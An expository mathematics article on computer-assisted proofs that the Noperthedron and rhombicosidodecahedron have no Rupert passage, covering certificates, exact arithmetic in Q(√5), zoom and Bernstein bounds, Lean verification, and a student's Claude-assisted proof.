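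The number r is a lower limit on the three distances from the centre, and each |MQ| must exceed r + √2 ε. The number δ is half the largest distance between matching corners of the two shadows at the central pose, so it is 0 if that pose is coincident. For very small ε, the left side is the cosine of the angle at the corner MQ between the centre and MQ′, so the condition requires every such angle to be acute. If an angle were obtuse, a point could move from the corner into the shadow and get farther from the centre.

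The octahedron seen along (1, 1, 1) meets all three conditions. The vertices (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have shadows at every second corner of the hexagon, and the triangle these form contains the centre. At each of these corners the angles are 0, 30 or 60 degrees. With ε = 0.04 and r = 0.7, the tightest comparison is 0.208 > 0.128, so the theorem applies. The paper's suggested ε = 0.05 is slightly too large, since 0.149 is less than the required 0.160, but this error affects only the illustration. These three vertices can also be handled directly. The squares of their shadows' distances from the centre always add up to 2, so if one distance increases, another has to decrease.

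Different orientations can also produce identical shadows. For instance, the Noperthedron's shadow from above looks the same after every turn of 12 degrees. The full theorem therefore allows different triples of vertices for the inner and outer copies, as long as a rotation or reflection takes one triple to the other.

### Rounding and the certificate

Computers normally round numbers to about 16 digits, and some of the inequalities in the proof hold only narrowly. Steininger and Yurkevich therefore proved second versions of both theorems that a program can check with fractions. They replaced sine and cosine with polynomials of degree 25 and 24, and cut off the vertices' coordinates after 16 decimal places. Each polynomial differs from the true sine or cosine by at most 10⁻¹⁰/7 at every angle the proof needs.

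The theorems then add a safety margin for these errors. The fraction version of the global theorem, for example, subtracts 4κ(1 + 3ε) from G and adds 3κ(1 + 2ε) to H(P). If the inequality still holds, so does the exact one. The program also replaces √2 with 1.42 and √5 with 2.24, which are slightly too large and make the conditions stricter. It chooses a w whose coordinates are both fractions and whose length is exactly 1.

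The proof uses two programs. The first, written in the statistical language R, uses ordinary rounded arithmetic to search for a suitable set of boxes. The search took about seven hours on a good PC. The program writes a certificate, a table in which each row records how to cut up one box or how to rule it out. A row that uses the global theorem gives S and w, and a row that uses the local theorem gives the two triples of vertices and r. The second program, written in the algebra system SageMath, checks that the boxes cover the whole range and that the stated theorem rules out each box. Only the second program is part of the proof, because a mistake in the R program could produce a certificate that fails the check but could not make a false theorem pass.

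| Rows of the certificate | Number | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ruled out by the global theorem | 17,492,530 | about 16 hours |
| Boxes ruled out by the local theorem | 622,715 | about 10 hours |
| Boxes cut into smaller ones | 585,200 | about 1 hour, for the covering |

The two theorems together rule out 18,115,245 boxes. If the boxes were equal cubes, each would be about 2.5 degrees wide. The local theorem rules out only 3.4% of them, but each of those takes far longer to check because the program has to compare three vertices with all the others. Steininger and Yurkevich put the total running time at about 30 hours. The certificate takes up 2.5 gigabytes. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, also lists a Lean proof of the result.

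### The view that defeats the local theorem

The global theorem works equally well for the rhombicosidodecahedron. The local theorem does not, and the view from directly above shows why. Looking down the z-axis means dropping the z-coordinate from each of the 60 vertices. With edges of length 2, the outline has 12 corners:

(±τ³, ±1), (±1, ±τ³) and (±τ², ±(2 + τ)).

Each of the four corners (±τ², ±(2 + τ)) comes from a single vertex at height 0, which is on neither the viewer's side nor the far side. The vertex therefore violates the same-side condition for every ε. A slight tilt raises or lowers it, depending on the direction of the tilt.

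Each of the other eight corners is the shadow of two vertices, one at height 1 and the other directly behind it at height −1. If Q and Q′ are these two vertices, M(Q − Q′) is zero, so the left side of the locally-farthest condition is negative and the condition fails. No corner of this outline can be one of the three that the theorem needs.

A small tilt in any direction moves one vertex of each pair away from the centre, so all eight doubled corners move outwards at once. The local theorem has to rule out such a movement for its three vertices. A tilt of one degree towards the x-axis moves the corners (±τ³, ±1) outwards by about 0.016 and the corners (±1, ±τ³) outwards by about 0.004. It moves the four side-on corners inwards, but only by about 0.0002. An outer shadow tilted in this way has more room at eight corners and very slightly less at the other four, so an argument from distances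 can use only those four.

If we look at a solid at right angles to one of its mirror planes, every vertex off the plane has its mirror image directly in front of it or behind it, and every vertex in the plane is side-on. The local theorem must therefore fail for any solid with a mirror plane, and the rhombicosidodecahedron has 15 mirror planes.

Steininger and Yurkevich found another way to rule out passages in the region around the view from above, using a system of polynomial inequalities like the one in their 2021 decision procedure. But the local theorem also failed in about 2% of randomly chosen viewing directions, and some of the remaining regions were even harder than the one around the top view. They dropped the rhombicosidodecahedron and looked for a solid that their theorem could handle from every direction.

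### Designing a solid for the proof

Steininger and Yurkevich began with an online database of polyhedra. The most promising candidate had 132 pentagonal faces and the rotational symmetry of an icosahedron. The local theorem covered every viewing direction except one, and polynomial methods could handle that one. They were not satisfied with this mixed solution, and the icosahedral symmetry made it awkward to reduce the range of poses.

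They therefore decided to build their own solid. It needed symmetry about its centre, so that five angles would be enough to describe a pose, and as much rotational symmetry as possible, to narrow the ranges of those angles. It also had to have no mirror plane, and few enough vertices to keep the calculations manageable.

An antiprism satisfies some of these requirements. It consists of two parallel regular polygons, one turned relative to the other, with a band of triangles between them. If each polygon has an odd number of corners, the antiprism is symmetric about its centre. A single antiprism has mirror planes, but combining several with different twists can remove these while keeping the rotations and the central symmetry. The Noperthedron combines three antiprisms, one for each of its three starting points, whose 30 images are the antiprism's vertices. Steininger and Yurkevich chose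 polygons with 15 corners as a compromise between the number of vertices and the range of poses.

A computer then searched for suitable starting points. It kept a solid only if the local theorem worked from every direction, then used the random search of 2021 to look for a passage through it. If it found none in a reasonable time, it attempted the full proof. After several weeks of computing, Steininger and Yurkevich chose the solid whose proof needed the smallest tree of boxes.

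In the January 2026 version of their paper, they still believed the rhombicosidodecahedron was non-Rupert and asked whether passages near coincident poses could be ruled out another way. Hervay's September 2026 proof and Smith's program get around the obstacle.

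## Hervay's proof and Smith's program

Because the local theorem failed for certain views, Steininger and Yurkevich needed either a new solid or a new method. They chose a new solid, the Noperthedron. B. Hervay found a new method and posted the preprint "Non-Rupertness of the Rhombicosidodecahedron" on Zenodo on 28 September 2026.

According to MathWorld's entry on the solid, Hervay uses symmetry to reduce the space of poses, covers what remains with 192,696 regions, and verifies them in exact arithmetic with numbers involving √5. The proof uses a "zoom lemma" and Bernstein polynomials close to poses already known not to be passages. MathWorld doesn't give Hervay's formulas, but each of these tools also works on cases small enough to check by hand.

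The theorem also fixes the solid's Nieuwland number at exactly 1, the value that Gosain and Grimmer's search had approached.

### Symmetry and the 192,696 regions

The rhombicosidodecahedron has 120 symmetries, of which 60 are rotations (counting the one that leaves everything in place) and 60 involve a reflection. Its 15 mirror planes cut the sphere of viewing directions into 120 equal triangles. The view from any point in one triangle is the same, up to a turn or a mirror image, as the view from the matching point in any other, so each copy only needs to be viewed from a single triangle. The corners of this triangle lie over the centres of a pentagonal face, a triangular face and a square face, and its sides measure about 37, 32 and 21 degrees.

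Restricting both copies in this way makes the space 120 × 120 = 14,400 times smaller. Every shadow has half-turn symmetry, so the angle α needs to cover only half a turn. But one shadow may also appear as its mirror image, which doubles the number of cases and cancels that halving. The same count for the Noperthedron, which has 30 symmetries, gives 30 × 30 = 900, the factor Steininger and Yurkevich used.

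The triangle is harder to divide into boxes of angles than the Noperthedron's ranges, because its sides are arcs of great circles and cannot all follow lines of constant θ or φ. But it brings many difficult views together. The local theorem did not work for the view from directly above, which is straight onto a square face. Any line perpendicular to one of the 15 mirror planes also passes through the centres of two squares, so all 30 views along these lines become one corner of the triangle.

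Symmetry does not remove the surface of coincident poses, and some views have several such poses. The shadow repeats every 36 degrees of rotation when we look straight at a pentagon, and every 60 degrees when we look straight at a triangle.

Hervay's proof uses 192,696 regions, and the Noperthedron's certificate has about 94 times as many boxes. If Hervay used all of the symmetry, the space to cover was 16 times smaller than the Noperthedron's, which would explain much of the difference. The average region would then have about six times the volume of the Noperthedron's average box.

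### Exact arithmetic with √5

Since the golden ratio τ is (1 + √5)/2, the solid's coordinates all have the form a + b√5, where a and b are fractions. For example, τ³ = 2 + √5. Mathematicians write Q(√5) for the set of all such numbers. Sums and products stay in the set:

(a + b√5)(c + d√5) = (ac + 5bd) + (ad + bc)√5.

Quotients of numbers of the form a + b√5, with a and b rational, also have that form. When a fraction has a + b√5 on the bottom, multiplying the top and bottom by a − b√5 turns the bottom into the rational number a² − 5b². A program can store each number as the pair (a, b), without using a decimal approximation of √5.

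The program also has to decide whether a number a + b√5 is positive. This is easy when a and b have the same sign. When the signs differ, it compares a² with 5b². For instance, 9 − 4√5 is positive because 9² = 81 is greater than (4√5)² = 80.

This number comes up in the view from directly above. With edges of length 2, the outline has an upright side on the line x = τ³, between the corners (τ³, 1) and (τ³, −1). Suppose the outer copy stays still while the inner shadow turns anticlockwise by an angle α. Its corner at (τ³, −1) swings upwards and to the right, and passes the upright side by

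τ³ cos α + sin α − τ³.

For the turn with cos α = 273/305 and sin α = 136/305, which is about 26.5 degrees, the expression equals 8(9 − 4√5)/305, or about 0.0015. This is positive because 9² = 81 is greater than (4√5)² = 80, so the corner is still outside, but only just.

The cosine and sine are fractions because they come from the substitution t = tan(α/2) in Steininger and Yurkevich's 2021 decision procedure, with t = 4/17. The same substitution produces polynomial inequalities of the kind MathWorld describes in Hervay's proof.

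Rounded arithmetic can get such signs wrong. The eighth power of 9 − 4√5 is

5374978561 − 2403763488√5,

which is positive but smaller than a ten-billionth. Ordinary 16-digit arithmetic stores numbers of this size only to about the nearest millionth, so a program that uses it gets 0. With exact arithmetic, the program squares both terms, finds that the first square is larger by exactly 1, and concludes that the number is positive.

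With exact arithmetic, a program can also determine when a value is exactly zero. In the view from above, the point (2τ, τ²) is at zero distance from the slanting side between the corners (τ³, 1) and (τ², 2 + τ). The step from the first corner to this point is (−1, τ), and the step to the second corner is τ times as long in the same direction. Rounding might place the point slightly inside or outside the outline. Exact calculation avoids this error, so it does not need the safety margins of the Noperthedron proof.

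### The zoom lemma

Exact arithmetic does not help with the coincident poses, where the gap between a corner and the outline is exactly zero. MathWorld describes the zoom lemma as removing "vanishing distance factors" from the polynomial inequalities. The turning corner in the previous example shows how this can work.

Written in terms of t, the distance by which the corner passes the upright side is

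t · h(t), where h(t) = 2(1 − τ³t)/(1 + t²).

The distance is 0 at t = 0, so no positive lower bound holds for the whole range from t = 0 to t = 4/17.

The factor h equals 2 at t = 0. As t grows, 1 − τ³t falls, but at t = 4/17 it is still (9 − 4√5)/17, which is positive. So h is positive on the whole range, and the product t · h(t) is positive everywhere except at t = 0. This one calculation excludes every anticlockwise turn up to 26.5 degrees, however small. The only exception is the coincident pose at t = 0, which is not a passage. The mirror-image argument covers clockwise turns.

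An easier argument excludes these particular turns. Both copies have the same viewing direction, so their shadows have the same area and neither can contain the other with room to spare. When the viewing directions differ, the outer shadow may be larger, so comparing areas is no longer enough.

Suppose, for example, that the inner copy stays as it is and the outer copy tilts by a small angle β about the y-axis. Each shadow has a corner that comes from the side-on vertex (τ², 2 + τ, 0). The tilt leaves the height of the outer corner on the page unchanged, but moves it from x = τ² to x = τ² cos β. At that height, this corner is the rightmost point of the outer shadow. The inner corner therefore lies outside by

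τ²(1 − cos β) = t² · 2τ²/(1 + t²), where now t = tan(β/2).

For a tilt of one degree, this is only about 0.0004. The local theorem cannot use this vertex, but dividing by t² leaves a factor close to 2τ² ≈ 5.2, which is well above zero.

The distance now has t as a factor twice, whereas for a turn it has t only once. Halving a tilt therefore reduces how far the corner sticks out to about a quarter, while halving a turn reduces it to about half. A proof has to deal with turns and tilts in every proportion, and with changes in both viewing directions.

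It also needs different corners for different movements. As a simplified example, suppose two numbers a and b describe a small movement away from a coincident pose, and four corners stick out by a, −a, b and −b, where a negative value means the corner lies inside. No single corner sticks out for every movement, but at least one does unless a = b = 0. If r = √(a² + b²) is the size of the movement, the largest of the four values is at least r/√2. Dividing that value by r gives a number that is at least 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in every direction, even as r shrinks to zero. One can then divide the directions into finitely many ranges and use a suitable corner for each.

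Dividing by the distance magnifies the tiny gaps near the coincident pose to an ordinary size, so a program can bound them as it would anywhere else.

### Bernstein polynomials

Once the vanishing factors are gone, the program has to prove that the remaining polynomials have the right sign throughout a region. According to MathWorld, Hervay does this by writing them as combinations of products of Bernstein polynomials.

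For one variable between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomials of degree 2 are (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x². None of them is negative on this range, and they always add up to 1, because their sum is the square of (1 − x) + x. In a combination

b₀(1 − x)² + b₁ · 2x(1 − x) + b₂x²,

they therefore act as weights, and the result is a weighted average of the coefficients b₀, b₁ and b₂. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest number that goes into it, so if all three coefficients are positive, the polynomial is positive on the whole range.

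Converting a polynomial into this form is simple. For a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², the coefficients are

b₀ = a₀, b₁ = a₀ + a₁/2 and b₂ = a₀ + a₁ + a₂.

The polynomial x² − x + 1 has Bernstein coefficients 1, 1/2 and 1, so it is at least 1/2 everywhere between 0 and 1. Its true minimum is 3/4. Converting to Bernstein form uses only addition and division by whole numbers, so if a polynomial's original coefficients are in Q(√5), its Bernstein coefficients are too, and the program can determine every sign exactly.

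A polynomial can have a negative Bernstein coefficient and still be positive throughout the range being checked. On the range from 0 to 1, x² − x + 3/10 has coefficients 3/10, −1/5 and 3/10, although it never falls below 1/20. Cutting the range in half resolves this. Averaging neighbouring coefficients gives 1/20 and 1/20, and averaging these two gives 1/20 again. The coefficients for the left half are then 3/10, 1/20 and 1/20, and those for the right half are 1/20, 1/20 and 3/10. All of them are positive, which proves that the polynomial is positive on the whole range.

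This would not be enough at a coincident pose. The first coefficient b₀ always equals the polynomial's value at x = 0, so if the gap vanishes there, b₀ is zero no matter how many times the program divides the range. The zoom lemma has to remove the vanishing factor first.

With several variables, each weight is a product of Bernstein polynomials, one for each variable. If two variables x and y each occur only to the first power, the weights are (1 − x)(1 − y), x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and xy, and the coefficients are the polynomial's values at the four corners of the unit square. For 2 − x − y + xy these are 2, 1, 1 and 1, which proves that the polynomial is at least 1 on the whole square. A polynomial in five variables has 3⁵ = 243 Bernstein coefficients if it has degree 2 in each variable, and 5⁵ = 3,125 if it has degree 4 in each.

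The Lean proof for the Noperthedron listed on Reservoir also uses Bernstein bounds of degree 2, on boxes with five coordinates. *No regular icosahedron has a rational point on every face* (Levit, 2026) uses exact polynomial bounds for a different problem about a solid with the same symmetry as the rhombicosidodecahedron. It proves that a regular icosahedron, whatever its size and position, cannot have a point with rational coordinates on each of its 20 faces. The proof first swaps √5 for −√5, which preserves every sum and product, to turn the problem into one about separating ten intervals. It then solves that problem with a case analysis that uses 48 certificates.

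Levit used no rounded arithmetic and no Lipschitz estimates, which bound the change in a quantity by its greatest rate of change times the distance. Such estimates are often weaker than Bernstein bounds. For example, x² − x + 1 is 3/4 at the middle of the range, and its rate of change is at most 1. Every point is within 1/2 of the middle, so the Lipschitz estimate shows only that the polynomial is at least 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, while the Bernstein coefficients show that it is at least 1/2. Lean checked Levit's whole argument, including all the certificates.

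### What the Python checker leaves to the Rust program

Hervay's proof relies on a program in Rust, a programming language known for speed. A separate checker in Python accompanies it. MathWorld describes the division of work between them as follows:

- The Python checker verifies the final records of the proof.
- The Python checker also verifies that these records cover the space they are supposed to cover.
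- For the "zoom-cover cells", the Python checker relies on the Rust program's verification.

The name "zoom-cover cells" suggests that these are the pieces to which the proof applies the zoom lemma. MathWorld does not report how many there are or how many of the 192,696 regions depend on them.

Checking coverage is as necessary as checking the records. Suppose a proof has to deal with every number from 0 to 1, and its records correctly exclude the ranges from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 1. The theorem would remain unproved because no record deals with 0.45. The Python checker should catch such a gap, as well as a mistake in a final record.

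The Python checker does not independently verify the hardest part of the proof, the zoom-cover cells for poses where the ordinary test cannot work. It would not catch a bug that made the Rust program accept a faulty cell. Exact arithmetic excludes rounding errors, but a program can still use a wrong formula or omit a case. To confirm this part independently, someone would have to examine the Rust code or write another program for the same cells.

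Hervay's proof therefore depends on the Rust program, whereas the second program in the Noperthedron proof checks every box itself.

### Smith's Nopert.jl

O. Smith published a program called Nopert.jl on GitHub in 2026. The ".jl" ending is usual for packages in Julia, a programming language for numerical computing. MathWorld's entry does not describe Smith's method or how the program handles coincident poses. It gives only the year, so it does not show whether the program came before or after Hervay's preprint.

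MathWorld doesn't mention Hervay or Smith using AI, but a short encyclopedia entry might leave that out. Levit's paper states that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude produced both the mathematical argument and its Lean version under Levit's direction.

In Korea JoongAng Daily's *15-year-old claims AI helped crack 300-year-old math puzzle*, Jung said that another paper had reached the same conclusion at about the same time using a different approach. The article does not name that paper, but Hervay's preprint, posted a week before Jung's, fits the description.

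## Jung's paper and Claude's part in it

Jung told Korea JoongAng Daily that he had Claude write code for the problem and then reviewed the results. He chose the topic and set the direction himself, without a professor or other adviser. The calculations took about 38 hours on his laptop.

Neither the newspaper nor MathWorld explains how Jung's proof uses symmetry, what its boxes are, or how it rules them out, handles coincident poses and controls rounding. The newspaper also doesn't report which Claude model Jung used, whether Claude drafted the written argument as well as the code, or whether Jung has revised the paper since posting it.

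### What the generated code has to get right

Claude wrote a program, and the laptop ran it. The theorem remains unproved unless that program tests the right inequalities on a complete set of boxes. The proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program, Claude's opinion about the solid, or its confidence in the code.

If Jung's code separates the search from the check, as the Noperthedron proof does, a reader needs to examine only the checker and the argument behind it. If a single program both chooses the boxes and rules them out, the reader needs to examine the whole program.

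Someone reviewing the results can miss serious mistakes in the program, because a faulty program's output can look just like a correct one's. Suppose a program used the global theorem but left out the ε² terms. In the octahedron example, the correct test works for boxes that reach about 9 degrees from the central pose, but the faulty test would accept boxes that reach almost 24 degrees.

One useful check is to run the same program on a solid that has a passage. The icosidodecahedron is a good choice because it has the same 120 symmetries as the rhombicosidodecahedron, its coordinates also involve the golden ratio, and its best known passage leaves room for a copy less than 0.1% larger. If the program reports that it has excluded every box for this solid, something is wrong. This check would expose a test that accepts everything, but it could miss a subtler error. The newspaper doesn't mention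 whether Jung tried anything like it.

The code for the coincident poses deserves the closest reading, because a valid proof needs something there to replace the local theorem of Steininger and Yurkevich. A program that stopped dividing boxes below a certain size would leave a thin layer of poses around the coincident ones unchecked, and that layer could contain a passage.

### Is 38 hours plausible?

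A rough calculation shows how much work the ordinary boxes require. Suppose the edges have length 2, and we view the inner copy straight onto a pentagon and the outer copy straight onto a square. The inner shadow is a regular decagon whose corners are 4.454 from the centre and whose opposite sides are 2τ³ ≈ 8.472 apart. The outer shadow is the 12-cornered outline seen from directly above, which is also exactly 2τ³ wide from left to right and from top to bottom.

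A regular decagon is narrowest between opposite sides, so at best it can match the outer shadow's width in one of these two directions. Its corners then point in the other direction, where it is 8.908 wide and sticks out. Turning it by 9 degrees is the best compromise, making it 8.798 wide in both directions. It still sticks out by 0.163 on each of the four sides, so no turn makes it fit.

Swapping the two copies doesn't help, because the view onto the square has four corners 4.466 from the centre, farther out than any corner of the decagon.

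The gap of 0.163 determines how large a box we can exclude around the first of these poses. Dividing the gap by the solid's radius, 4.466, gives 0.0365. The simpler test, which uses only the greatest possible movement of each shadow, requires this scaled gap to exceed about 3.65ε, which allows ε = 0.01, or a little over half a degree.

Now suppose that this gap is typical and that the program uses all 120 symmetries for each copy. Each viewing direction then covers a triangle of area 4π/120 on a sphere of radius 1. The turn contributes a factor of 2π, made up of half a turn for each of the two mirror-image cases. The space of poses has volume

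2π × (4π/120)² ≈ 0.069.

A box with sides of 2ε = 0.02 has volume 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, so filling the space takes about 21.5 million boxes. The Noperthedron checker needed about 3.3 milliseconds for each box that the global theorem excluded. At that speed, checking all the boxes would take about 20 hours.

This estimate depends heavily on the program's design. Sign changes and cyclic shifts, the symmetries easiest to see in the coordinates, together give only 24, and a program that used just these would need 25 times as many boxes. A program that used the full global theorem would need far fewer boxes than one that used the simpler test, perhaps by a factor of 30 or more if the gain is as large as in the octahedron example.

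The estimate also leaves out the extra work near coincident poses. A running time of 38 hours is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show which method Jung used. Other people could repeat a run that short on their own computers. Getting the same output would confirm that Jung reported it correctly, but not that the program tests the right conditions.

### Comparison with Hervay's proof

Jung didn't explain to the newspaper how his approach differs from the one in the other paper he mentioned, probably Hervay's. It's unclear from the article whether Jung's paper cites Hervay or Smith.

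Hervay's methods are better documented than Jung's. A detailed comparison would start with the zoom-cover cells, which the Python checker leaves to the Rust program. If Jung's code handles the same poses with a different argument and passes an independent check, it would support that part of Hervay's proof.

The papers' shared conclusion is much weaker evidence that Jung's proof is correct. A program that wrongly excluded every box would reach the same conclusion, which the random search of 2021 had already made likely. If Hervay's proof is correct, the theorem is true even if Jung's proof contains a mistake.

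Jung also shared the paper on Reddit, where it ranked first among the popular posts on a forum about coding with Claude. The critics the newspaper quoted questioned whether he understood the work, but none pointed to a faulty lemma, a missing box or an error in the code.

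## How such proofs are checked by machine: the Noperthedron in Lean

A computer-assisted proof can contain a serious mistake even if its theorem is true. Jason Reed, David Renshaw and other contributors have removed most of this risk for the Noperthedron by rewriting its proof in Lean, where a small trusted program checks every step. The rhombicosidodecahedron does not seem to have a Lean proof yet.

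### Five kinds of error

The written argument may contain a false lemma. The program may test the wrong conditions for a lemma, for example by leaving out a term. The boxes may not cover every pose, and rounding may make a false inequality look true. In a Lean proof, the formal statement may also fail to express the intended theorem.

Running the same program again catches almost none of these errors, because it repeats the same lemma, code and boxes, and usually the same rounding. It can only expose one-off faults, such as a damaged file or a misreported result. A second program catches more if someone writes it from the paper and not from the first program. It can use exact arithmetic and check the coverage, but it still depends on the paper's lemmas being correct. A Lean proof verifies the lemmas, the program and the coverage together.

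| Error | Same program again | Separate checker | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lemma | missed | missed if it uses the same lemma | caught |
| Program does not match the lemma | missed | caught, unless it repeats the mistake | caught |
| Gap in the cover | missed | caught if it checks coverage | caught |
| Rounding error | usually missed | caught if its arithmetic is exact | caught |
| Formal statement does not express the intended theorem | missed | missed | missed |

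The last kind of error is in the statement of the theorem. One such mistake came up in a thread that Renshaw opened on the Lean community's forum (*Rupert.lean*, 2025). Reed had drafted a Lean version of the question whether every convex polyhedron is Rupert, for a public collection of formal conjectures. Joseph Myers noticed that the draft excluded only empty solids, not all solids with an empty interior, so a single point would have counted as a polyhedron. A point's shadow is also a point, which has no interior for another shadow to fit inside, so the point would have been a worthless counterexample. Lean would have accepted it, so a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question.

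### The first version

Renshaw and Reed began with solids that have passages, and by June 2025 they had a Lean proof for the triakis tetrahedron. On 23 November 2025 Renshaw announced that they had started on the Noperthedron. A forum user called ohhaimark had been working separately on the same proof, and by early January Renshaw and Reed had merged that work into theirs.

This version followed the 2025 paper closely, and *Rupert Counterexample* (Renshaw and Reed, 2026) wrote out its plan lemma by lemma. Renshaw and Reed found a small error in the 2025 paper, in a lemma that gives a condition under which a vertex's shadow stays more than a distance r from the centre throughout a box. The paper treats the triangle inequality as strict, when it gives only "greater than or equal to". The lemma still holds because its other assumptions are strict.

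Their own text also misprints the second term of the polynomial for sin x as x³/3, where x³/3! is correct. With the printed term, the polynomial gives about 0.675 at x = 1, but sin 1 is about 0.841. Lean would reject the claimed error bounds for this polynomial.

The plan also prevents circular reasoning in the certificate. A row that divides a box into smaller boxes relies on the rows for those boxes, and if two rows relied on each other, neither would exclude anything. Each row may therefore refer only to later rows. Lean can then prove by induction, working back from the end of the table, that every valid row excludes its box.

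The edition of *Rupert Counterexample* that Renshaw and Reed compiled on 12 May 2026 was incomplete. Lean had accepted the proofs that a valid row excludes its box, but the edition marked the existence of a complete valid table with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The final theorems assumed such a table, so Lean had checked only that the Noperthedron is non-Rupert if a valid table exists.

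The finished first version therefore dates from after 12 May. The repository keeps it under the tag "lean-v4.35.0", according to the project's README in Reservoir's *Noperthedron* (2026). Reservoir's *rupert* (2026) lists a release of a companion project under the same tag on 13 October, which suggests a similar date for the tagged version here. The current version uses a different argument. Reservoir's *Noperthedron* dates the project's latest release to 25 November 2026. Neither the README nor the written plan mentions any use of AI.

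### Rotations without angles

The 2025 proof describes a pose by five angles, so its formulas contain many sines and cosines. The current Lean proof instead uses Cayley coordinates, which represent a rotation by an angle β about an axis as an arrow r = (a, b, c) that points along the axis and has length tan(β/2). For a rotation in the plane, this is the substitution t = tan(α/2) from the 2021 decision procedure.

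The rotation moves the point (1, 0, 0) to

(1 + a² − b² − c², 2(ab + c), 2(ac − b)) / (1 + a² + b² + c²),

and the formulas for (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) look similar. The denominator is always positive, so one can multiply it out of any inequality. That leaves polynomials in a, b and c. The proof still needs the sines and cosines of multiples of 24 degrees, because of the Noperthedron's symmetry, but these are fixed numbers. The checker keeps them in a table, and Lean proves how far each entry can be from the true value.

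Two more coordinates, u and v, fix the direction from which we see the outer copy. The arrow r describes how the inner copy is turned relative to the outer copy, so a pose again has five coordinates.

A half turn has no Cayley coordinates, since tan 90° is infinite, and rotations close to a half turn have very large ones. The proof therefore covers the rotations with five overlapping "charts", much as an atlas covers the globe with several flat maps. Each chart combines a fixed rotation with a Cayley rotation.

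### The exact blow-up

Steininger and Yurkevich call the poses in which the two copies nearly coincide the most complicated part of such a proof. In Cayley coordinates, two copies with the same orientation have r = 0, whatever the viewing direction. The octahedron with vertices (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1) shows how a blow-up deals with the poses near r = 0.

Suppose we see the outer octahedron along the direction (1, 1, 1), so that its shadow is a regular hexagon, and turn the inner copy by r = (a, b, c). The arrow (1, 0, −1) is perpendicular to the line of sight and points straight out of one side of the hexagon. Its scalar product with the outer copy's vertices is at most 1. For the inner vertex that started at (1, 0, 0), the scalar product exceeds 1 by

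(2b − 2ac − 2b² − 2c²) / (1 + a² + b² + c²).

If this quantity is positive, the vertex sticks out past that side. But the quantity shrinks to zero as r does, so no fixed safety margin works.

Suppose b is positive and at least as large in size as a and c. Write b = s, a = ps and c = qs, where p and q lie between −1 and 1. The number s measures the size of the rotation, while p and q give its direction. The excess becomes

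2s · (1 − s(1 + pq + q²)) / (1 + s²(1 + p² + q²)).

Only the factor s is zero at r = 0. Since 1 + pq + q² is at most 3, the part in brackets is positive whenever s is less than 1/3, including at s = 0. This excludes all such rotations, however small.

If b is negative, or if a or c is the largest coordinate, another vertex and side of the hexagon give the same bound. Six calculations therefore exclude every rotation whose coordinates are all less than 1/3 in size, except r = 0, where the shadows coincide. The excluded rotations include turns of up to almost 37 degrees about any of the three coordinate axes.

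Geometers call this a blow-up. It replaces the point r = 0 with all the directions leading away from it, and it is exact because the polynomial is divisible by s. Rounding the vertices before this step could leave an error that doesn't shrink with s, and close to r = 0 this error would be larger than the excess. The octahedron calculation uses a single viewing direction. The Lean proof also has to handle ranges of u and v, so it uses polynomials in all five coordinates.

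### From a Rust search to a theorem

The Lean proof starts with a search program in Rust, which uses ordinary rounded arithmetic. The search takes about 15 minutes on 16 processor cores and produces a certificate in the form of a tree. The tree records how the search cuts 15 starting boxes into smaller ones until some test excludes each remaining box, called a "leaf". The certificate has 212,601 leaves and takes up 3.2 megabytes. The SageMath proof needed about 85 times as many boxes and a file almost 800 times as large.

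As with the R program in the 2025 proof, nobody has to trust this search, because a separate checker written in Lean goes through the tree and tests each leaf. Some leaves need no geometry, because symmetry makes their poses redundant or another chart covers them. For leaves near coincident poses, the checker uses the blow-up. For most others, it looks for a vertex of the inner copy that sticks out at every pose in the box.

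It can also use a point on the line between two vertices. If that point's shadow lies outside the outer shadow, at least one of the vertices must stick out too. This helps when different vertices stick out in different parts of a box. Suppose one sticks out by 3x − 1 and another by 2 − 3x, where x runs from 0 to 1 across the box. Each value is negative somewhere, but their midpoint always sticks out by 1/2.

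These tests need lower bounds for polynomials, which the checker gets from the polynomials' ordinary or Bernstein coefficients. Lean has a fast built-in way to multiply large whole numbers, so the checker multiplies polynomials by packing the coefficients of each into one large whole number. For example, to multiply 2 + 3x by 4 + 5x, we can set x = 1000 and calculate 3002 × 5004 = 15,022,008. Reading this in groups of three digits gives 15, 22 and 8, so the product is 8 + 22x + 15x².

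The central theorem, kernel_sound, states that if the checker accepts a tree for each of the 15 starting boxes, then the Noperthedron is non-Rupert. Its proof includes the reduction by symmetry, the coverage of the remaining poses and the correctness of every test. A bug that made the checker accept a bad leaf would have blocked this proof.

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, then runs the checker on the actual trees. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that needs to be trusted, and call everything else, including code written by a language model, "untrusted search". The check takes about five minutes on a machine with 16 cores, or 1.2 hours of processor time, compared with about 30 hours for the SageMath proof. Each leaf takes several times as long to check as a SageMath box, but there are far fewer leaves than boxes.

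At the end, Lean prints the axioms on which the theorem depends. There are three, all standard in Lean:

- **propext:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Classical.choice:** one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- **Quot.sound:** if one groups objects by some relation, related objects end up in the same group.

Shortcuts such as a remaining "sorry" or the command "native_decide" would also appear in the list as extra axioms. "native_decide" runs a calculation as compiled code, outside the kernel. The forum user GasStationManager (2025), in *Automated verification of native_decide*, warns that using it means trusting Lean's entire compiler, and that people have exploited it to prove false statements. AI systems often use it in the proofs they write. In November 2025 Renshaw expected that checking the 18 million regions of the original proof might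 require compiled code, but the smaller certificate makes this unnecessary.

### What the agreement of three programs shows

Hervay, Smith and Jung each wrote or commissioned a program for the rhombicosidodecahedron, and none of the three found a passage. Their agreement is stronger evidence that no passage exists if any mistakes they made would be independent.

Suppose each proof has a one in ten chance of containing a serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three proofs fail is one in a thousand. But if there is also a one in twenty chance that all three use the same false lemma, the chance that they all fail is at least one in twenty, and adding more programs that use this lemma doesn't reduce it. AI-written code could also lead to shared errors, since one model may make the same mistake for different users. So far, only Jung is known to have used AI for this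 solid.

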